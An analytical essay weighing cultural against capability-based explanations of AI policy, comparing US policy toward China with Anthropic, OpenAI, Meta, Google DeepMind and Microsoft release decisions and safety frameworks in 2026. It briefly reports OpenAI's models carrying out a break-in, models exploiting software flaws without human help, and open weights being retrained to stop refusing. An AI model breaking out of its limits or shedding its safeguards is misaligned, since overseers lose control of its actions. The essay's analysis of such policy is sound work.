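The material changes were large. The United States spent about 13 times as much as China on defence in the 1990s, seven times as much in 2010 and 3.7 times as much in 2015. In the second period, the Pentagon's research agency offered prizes for driverless vehicles and left companies to set most of their own rules. In the third, the Pentagon created a central office to coordinate AI across the department. In the fourth, the government restricted exports of AI chips to China and drew up a list of approved drones. The Pentagon's threats against Anthropic in February 2026 appear to continue this pattern.

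Johansen and Kruck also tested an explanation based on the beliefs of presidents and parties, and rejected it because policy did not change when the presidency passed from one party to the other. Voluntary guidelines suited the market-friendly George W. Bush, but they continued through Barack Obama's first term. The build-up inside government began in Obama's second term and peaked under Donald Trump, a Republican. Lobbying did not explain the policy either, since American chipmakers opposed the export controls that reduced their sales.

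Johansen and Kruck did not test strategic culture, but they describe four American policies in about thirty years. If American strategic culture lasts for generations, it cannot by itself explain those changes, though it might explain what stayed the same. The government did not take over the leading companies in any of the four periods, although a state worried about control could have considered it. The study was not designed to examine the options behind the policies, so it cannot establish whether officials ever considered a takeover or why they held back.

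Matching all four policies is impressive, since random guessing would do it only once in 24 tries if each policy had to belong to one period. But Johansen and Kruck knew the outcomes when they graded the periods, and one grade looks doubtful. They call technological change moderate in the mid to late 2010s, partly because patenting levelled off. They date the doubling of training compute every 3.4 months to the early 2020s, but OpenAI had reported that pace in 2018, for the years since 2012. If change was already strong in the mid to late 2010s, their theory predicts binding rules for that period, when the government was instead building up its own expertise.

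Their measure of rivalry is also only partly material, since it combines military spending with American officials' perception that China wanted to overturn the international order. The ratio of American to Chinese spending barely changed after 2015, so much of what kept rivalry "strong" in the 2020s was growing fear of Chinese intentions. That fear may have been justified, but it is a belief about a rival, like the race assumption, and could fit a cultural account as well.

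### Where each account does better

Capability explains when a state changes its policy, and in which direction, better than culture does. American controls on companies tightened as China's military spending caught up, and Ukraine turned to autonomous drones when jamming made piloted ones unreliable. Cultural traditions change too slowly to explain the timing of either change.

Culture is better at explaining which option a particular organisation passes over when it has the means to pursue several. Examples are the British navy's neglect of attacks on trade and the American planners' neglect of fire. In both cases, researchers had evidence of the habit that was independent of the decision. There is much less evidence for whole nations. On military AI, the Tartu study has the right design but too few cases, and the survey suggests that any national difference is among officials, not the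 public.

Germany may soon provide a better test. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the German government set up a special defence fund of €100 billion, and by 2024 Germany was spending more on its armed forces than Britain, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Germany's means and sense of threat have changed quickly, but by Gray's standard its strategic culture should not have. German use of military AI should catch up with British use if capability determines such choices, and lag behind it if culture does.

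A ministry's rules on what AI may do would be a better measure of a country's beliefs than the number of weapons in service, because the ministry can rewrite its rules within months, while procurement takes years whatever the country believes. If Germany's rules stay much stricter than Britain's after Germany's budget and fear of Russia have grown, neither money nor a lack of threat will explain the difference.

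## Companies with similar means that chose differently

Anthropic and OpenAI are a closer match than Germany and Britain. Both sell access to general-purpose models, hire from the same small pool of researchers and have rarely been more than a few months apart in capability. Comparing their choices is therefore a fairer test of whether culture or capability explains the differences.

AI companies with similar means still differ in who owns them, how they earn money, who their customers are, what the law allows them to do and how far ahead they are. Any of these differences could support a capability-based explanation of why two companies chose differently, so their choices are evidence for the role of culture only once these differences have been considered.

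### From withholding to open weights

A company that has trained a model has more choices than releasing it or not.

| Option | Who can use the model | What the developer can still do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold it | A few testers | Anything, including deleting it | Claude Mythos Preview during a one-day review in February 2026 |
| Use it internally | Employees | Monitor use and withdraw the model | Mythos Preview from 24 February |
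| Share it with vetted partners | Chosen organisations | Limit the purposes and end access | Mythos Preview from 7 April |
| Offer general access with safeguards | Any customer | Block dangerous requests and ban users | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 |
| Publish the weights | Anyone who downloads them | Very little, because it cannot recall copies | Meta's Muse Spark Open from October |

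A company can move down this list whenever it likes, but it cannot take back published weights. Any developer, whatever its culture, therefore has a reason to start near the top if it is unsure how dangerous its model is.

In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the largest version of GPT-2, a language model that could write passable news stories, because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce disinformation and spam. It instead published a version with 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), followed by one with 355 million in May and one with 774 million in August. It released the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two graduate students at Brown University had published their own copy, which they estimated would cost about $50,000 in cloud computing to train. Critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating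 the danger for publicity.

OpenAI had fewer options in 2019 because it had no ready way to offer general access with safeguards. It did not open a service that let customers use its models under supervision until 2020. Some of the people involved in GPT-2, including Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, later left to found Anthropic. If people take habits of caution with them to a new company, one would expect Anthropic to be the next developer to withhold a model.

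### Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic offered it to organisations that maintain important software, on condition that they used it only for cybersecurity. About 40 had access by early May.

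No written rule required Anthropic's restraint. The company stated in a footnote that the decision did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, and it had concluded that catastrophic risks from the model remained low. GovAI notes that the version of the policy adopted in February dropped all references to cyber operations. Because Anthropic was free to release the model, its restraint is better evidence of the company's outlook than compliance with a rule would have been.

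OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public about two weeks later. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had Mythos and GPT-5.5 attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Mythos completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10, and GPT-5.5 did better on a range of shorter hacking exercises, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Anthropic had expected rivals to need six to 18 months to catch up.

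OpenAI relied on different levels of access to the same abilities. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes how three versions respond to a request for a working attack on a published software flaw. The ordinary version refuses. The version for vetted defenders writes the attack but won't try it on a live target. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offered to a smaller group in May, will also try it on a live target. OpenAI had trained this version mainly to refuse less often, not to be better at hacking.

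The models may not have been quite equal. In later tests, AISI found that a newer version of Mythos completed the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts, against 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least that large in Mythos's favour would still occur almost one time in five, so this result alone is weak evidence of a difference. But the newer Mythos also completed a second simulated attack that no earlier model had completed. The UK tests suggest that Anthropic had a lead, though a much shorter one than it expected.

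Several material factors could explain Anthropic's choice. A company that believes it is at least six months ahead has less reason to hurry, whereas OpenAI could win customers by releasing a model better than any other on general sale. Anthropic may also have lacked computing power. In *Anthropic’s Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI*, Lee (2026) reports suspicions that the company could not have handled the extra demand, although it said its motive was purely safety. A shortage would explain why Anthropic kept the number of users small, but not why it limited them to cybersecurity work, since any paying customer would have used the same scarce chips.

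Others suspected that Anthropic's warnings were marketing, as they had with GPT-2. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* expresses sympathy for cynics who think the warnings are meant to promote Anthropic's models. A warning can be sincere and also good publicity, so the benefit to Anthropic does not show its motive.

Routine may also explain the difference. OpenAI was already vetting defenders for less restricted versions of GPT-5.4, so it had a procedure it could extend to GPT-5.5. Anthropic said that wider access to Mythos would depend on whether it could build good enough safeguards. Each company may simply have offered what it had prepared, as the Air Force did during the Cuban missile crisis. Government pressure is a weaker explanation for Anthropic's original decision, because the reports that the White House had urged it not to widen access came about three weeks after that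 decision.

Anthropic ended its restraint after nine weeks and adopted an arrangement much like OpenAI's. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, which has the same underlying model as the more restricted Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5 hands risky questions about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Vetted users got Mythos 5, with some of the safeguards lifted.

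Anthropic's culture can hardly have changed in nine weeks, but by then a rival was selling a comparable model, and Anthropic had built its safeguards and, eight days earlier, confidentially filed for a share offering. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's head of product management, Dianne Na Penn, attributing the timing to greater confidence in the safeguards. That is plausible, because at least 95% of sessions in early data never needed the weaker model, so Anthropic could sell most of what customers wanted while blocking the rest. It charged them twice the price of its previous best model. Culture may explain why Anthropic began with vetted partners, but safeguards and competition better explain why it then released a model to the public.

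Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals. The comparison is no longer useful after that, because the two companies had similar models but different legal options. On 22 June OpenAI released an update to GPT-5.5-Cyber that scored 85.6% at reproducing known software vulnerabilities, against 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) found no explanation for why OpenAI could go ahead while Anthropic was fighting the controls.

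### Meta closes its weights and opens them again

Meta has reversed itself more than once. It launched its open-weight Llama models in February 2023, and in *Releasing New AI Research Models to Accelerate Innovation at Scale* (2024) it presented openness as a matter of principle, saying that access to the best AI creates opportunities for everyone. Even then, it opened some models only partly, such as Chameleon, whose key components it released for research use only.

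On 8 April 2026, the day after Anthropic's announcement about Mythos, Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) described this as a pivot from Meta's open strategy. In August Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a group of small models that run on a laptop. On 15 October it released Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters and can run on two desktop computers, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*.

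Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model in April. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg promised the same day that the Muse family would include open models. Meta's belief in openness may therefore have survived, but it does not explain the closed launch, and if it did survive, something else determined when Meta acted on it.

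Meta's market position may explain why it returned to open models. Its Llama models had received a middling reception, and it had spent heavily on a new laboratory to catch up. By July, according to Fortune (2026), Meta said an updated Muse Spark beat Google's latest Gemini model at coding and reasoning, but it trailed Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models on at least one coding measure. A company without the best closed model may still be able to offer the best American open one. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) similarly suggests that Meta returned to openness partly to regain momentum and set itself apart from its rivals.

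Meta can afford to give its models away because nearly all its revenue comes from advertising, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic would undercut their main business by doing the same. Google earns most of its money from advertising too, yet it generally keeps its most advanced models closed. Advertising revenue makes openness less costly, but it doesn't ensure that a company will choose it, and Google can also sell access to its models through its large cloud business.

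Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, so he can change the policy without persuading other shareholders, and an apparent change in the company's culture may be a change in his own views. New staff cannot explain both the April and October decisions. The new laboratory, led by Alexandr Wang, brought in people who had not built Llama and who could have introduced a preference for closed models in April, but the same laboratory was in place when Meta published the weights in October.

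Belief in a race with China can also lead to different release policies. Zuckerberg wants American open models to be the best in the world so that developers won't depend on Chinese ones. Amodei sees much the same rivalry and concludes that Washington should restrict China's access to chips.

Muse Spark was by most accounts weaker than the model Anthropic had judged too dangerous to publish, so Meta did not necessarily accept a risk that Anthropic had refused. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance* (2026) also reports that Meta gave the open version extra safety training and checked it against written release criteria. But developers who download a model can retrain it to stop refusing requests, so this training protects less than the filters on a closed model.

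### What the companies promise about halting

In May 2024, sixteen AI companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that they would set themselves. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting deployment and for halting development among the elements these policies share. But companies have written these conditions quite differently.

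| Company and version | When it would halt | What changes if a rival is less careful |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | It deploys "High" capability models only with safeguards, and halts development of "Critical" ones until it has specified adequate safeguards | It may lower its requirements, under four conditions |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | It makes a model generally available only after a governance body accepts the case that it is safe | Its adoption of the measures may depend on whether other companies adopt similar ones |
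| Meta, version 2 | It continues development only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", and deploys only with tested safeguards | Its risk thresholds contain no explicit allowance for this |
| xAI, August 2025 | It may temporarily shut down a system that makes a catastrophe materially more likely | Its numerical limits on dangerous answers do not depend on rivals |

OpenAI's written conditions for loosening its rule are demanding. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause still drew criticism when it appeared. OpenAI's management makes the final decision, as The Decoder noted, so the people who would benefit from loosening the rule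 also judge whether the conditions are met.

Google DeepMind's wording moved in the same direction as Anthropic's. In its first framework, from May 2024, the company said it would pause deployment or development, or take other precautions, if a model reached a danger threshold before safeguards were ready. In the 2025 versions, it described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, reasoning that they would do society little good if only one company adopted them. Anthropic gave similar reasons when it dropped its promise to pause.

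Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* mostly measures how much a model would help an attacker compared with a world that has no frontier AI, so a competitor's dangerous model doesn't make Meta's own look safer. One route to the highest threshold is an exception, because it applies when a model would "uniquely enable" an attack. Meta could argue that its model doesn't meet this test if a rival's can do the same, but it would still need safeguards before deployment if the model substantially contributed to the threat.

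Meta has also changed how it describes the choice. Its first framework, published in February 2025, labelled the responses to the two higher levels of risk "Stop development" and "Do not release". Version 2 changed these to "Develop with Mitigations" and "Deploy with mitigations". The conditions for going ahead are fairly similar, but staff who consult the new table start by assuming they will proceed and must find a reason to stop.

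Competition explains the clauses about rivals reasonably well. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind compete to build the most capable models, and all three have written such a clause despite their different histories. But they may also have copied each other. GovAI reports that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and a shared professional culture among the people who write these frameworks would produce similar clauses even if nobody was thinking about competitors.

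A framework's wording also doesn't reliably predict what a company will do. OpenAI, which many critics regard as the less cautious company, still had a binding rule about critical capabilities in August 2026 and slowed Astra because of it. Anthropic had dropped its own rule six months earlier. The companies' reputations would probably have suggested the opposite, but OpenAI was also reacting to a break-in by its own models, which gave it an unusually strong reason to be careful that month.

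### Microsoft puts human control first

In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for the models it builds itself. The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). It requires a model to accept being shut down and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

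The draft code restrains models more than it restrains Microsoft. A company could follow it fully and still train larger models as fast as it can, provided that none of them resists being switched off. The draft does rule out selling agents that finish more tasks by bending the rules, an option that competition might otherwise favour.

The code fits what Microsoft's leaders had already said. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, had called for a "humanist superintelligence" and said the company would reject AI race narratives, according to Digital Watch's *Suleyman sets limits for safer superintelligence at Microsoft*. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (February 2026) also covered loss of human control, among other dangers.

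Microsoft's interests favour the same choice. Its main customers are large organisations that want software they can audit and switch off. It also sells other companies' models, so it would lose less than Anthropic or OpenAI if its own models were slightly less capable. The two accounts will predict different things only when the ranking costs Microsoft money, for example if customers move to a rival whose agents finish more work by ignoring instructions. If Microsoft keeps the rule then, its customers' preferences will no longer explain why.

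### The decisions side by side

The table includes the two companies' terms for the Pentagon as well as the decisions about release and written restraint.

| Decision | Cultural account predicts | Capability-based account predicts | What happened | Better fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First release of a model with new hacking abilities, April 2026 | Anthropic holds back more than OpenAI | Similar releases, unless one has a long lead or too few chips | Anthropic chose vetted partners, OpenAI general access with safeguards | Culture, narrowly |
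| Anthropic's wider release, June 2026 | Restraint continues while the danger remains | Release once safeguards exist and a rival is selling | General release after nine weeks | Capability |
| Meta's policy on weights, April to October 2026 | Meta stays open | Policy changes with Meta's position | Closed, then open | Capability |
| Meta's and Google's best models, October 2026 | Meta opens, Google doesn't | Meta opens because it trails and sells little access | Meta opened, Google generally stayed closed | Neither |
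| Clauses about careless rivals | Companies differ according to their values | Companies at the frontier all want one | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have one | Capability, unless they copied |
| Terms for military use, February 2026 | Anthropic keeps its limits at a high cost | Both accept the Pentagon's clause | Anthropic refused, OpenAI accepted with safeguards | Culture |
| Microsoft's draft code, September 2026 | Control ranks above capability | The same, because customers want control | Draft published | Neither yet |

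The Pentagon dispute is the best evidence for the cultural explanation because Anthropic knew the threatened penalty before it refused, and OpenAI was willing to take the work on other terms. Anthropic also estimated that the penalties could cost it billions of dollars, which weakens the capability-based argument that the contract was small beside its other revenue and that a principled refusal might attract staff and customers.

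The comparison in the first row depends heavily on what "similar" means. If Anthropic really believed it had a lead of six to 18 months when it decided, its position differed from OpenAI's, even though their test scores turned out to be close. The capability-based account would then have predicted their different choices. If Anthropic's internal forecasts showed that the lead had driven the decision, even narrowly favoring the cultural explanation would overstate the evidence.

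### How much a handful of companies can show

Anyone who fills in such a table already knows what happened, and can easily fit each account's prediction to the result. A fairer test would record both predictions before the companies decide. It would also include routine decisions, such as the many releases in which Anthropic and OpenAI did much the same thing. People notice the cases in which companies diverge, which makes culture look more important than it is.

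There are also too few companies to separate the possible explanations. Even if culture, ownership, revenue, customers, legal exposure and relative position could each take only two values, they could combine in 2⁶ = 64 ways, and six companies can represent at most six of those combinations. Meta, for example, has a controlling founder, earns its money from advertising, has models that trail the best and has long praised openness. No other company shares all but one of these features, so nobody can compare companies to test whether changing a single feature would change the choice.

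The companies don't decide independently either. OpenAI knew about Mythos when it released GPT-5.5, and Anthropic knew about GPT-5.5 when it released Fable 5. In the 1880s, when the anthropologist Edward Tylor compared customs across hundreds of societies, the statistician Francis Galton pointed out that societies which had borrowed a custom from one another were not separate pieces of evidence. AI companies also borrow policies and hire staff from one another, so six frameworks with similar clauses may reflect only two or three independent decisions.

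Meta's reversals refute the idea that a company's professed values determine its release policy, and the Pentagon dispute counts strongly against the idea that any company in the same position would do the same. So few cases cannot show how much a typical decision depends on culture and how much on circumstances. Estimating that would require studying many more companies, or internal records showing which options executives compared before they knew what their rivals would do.
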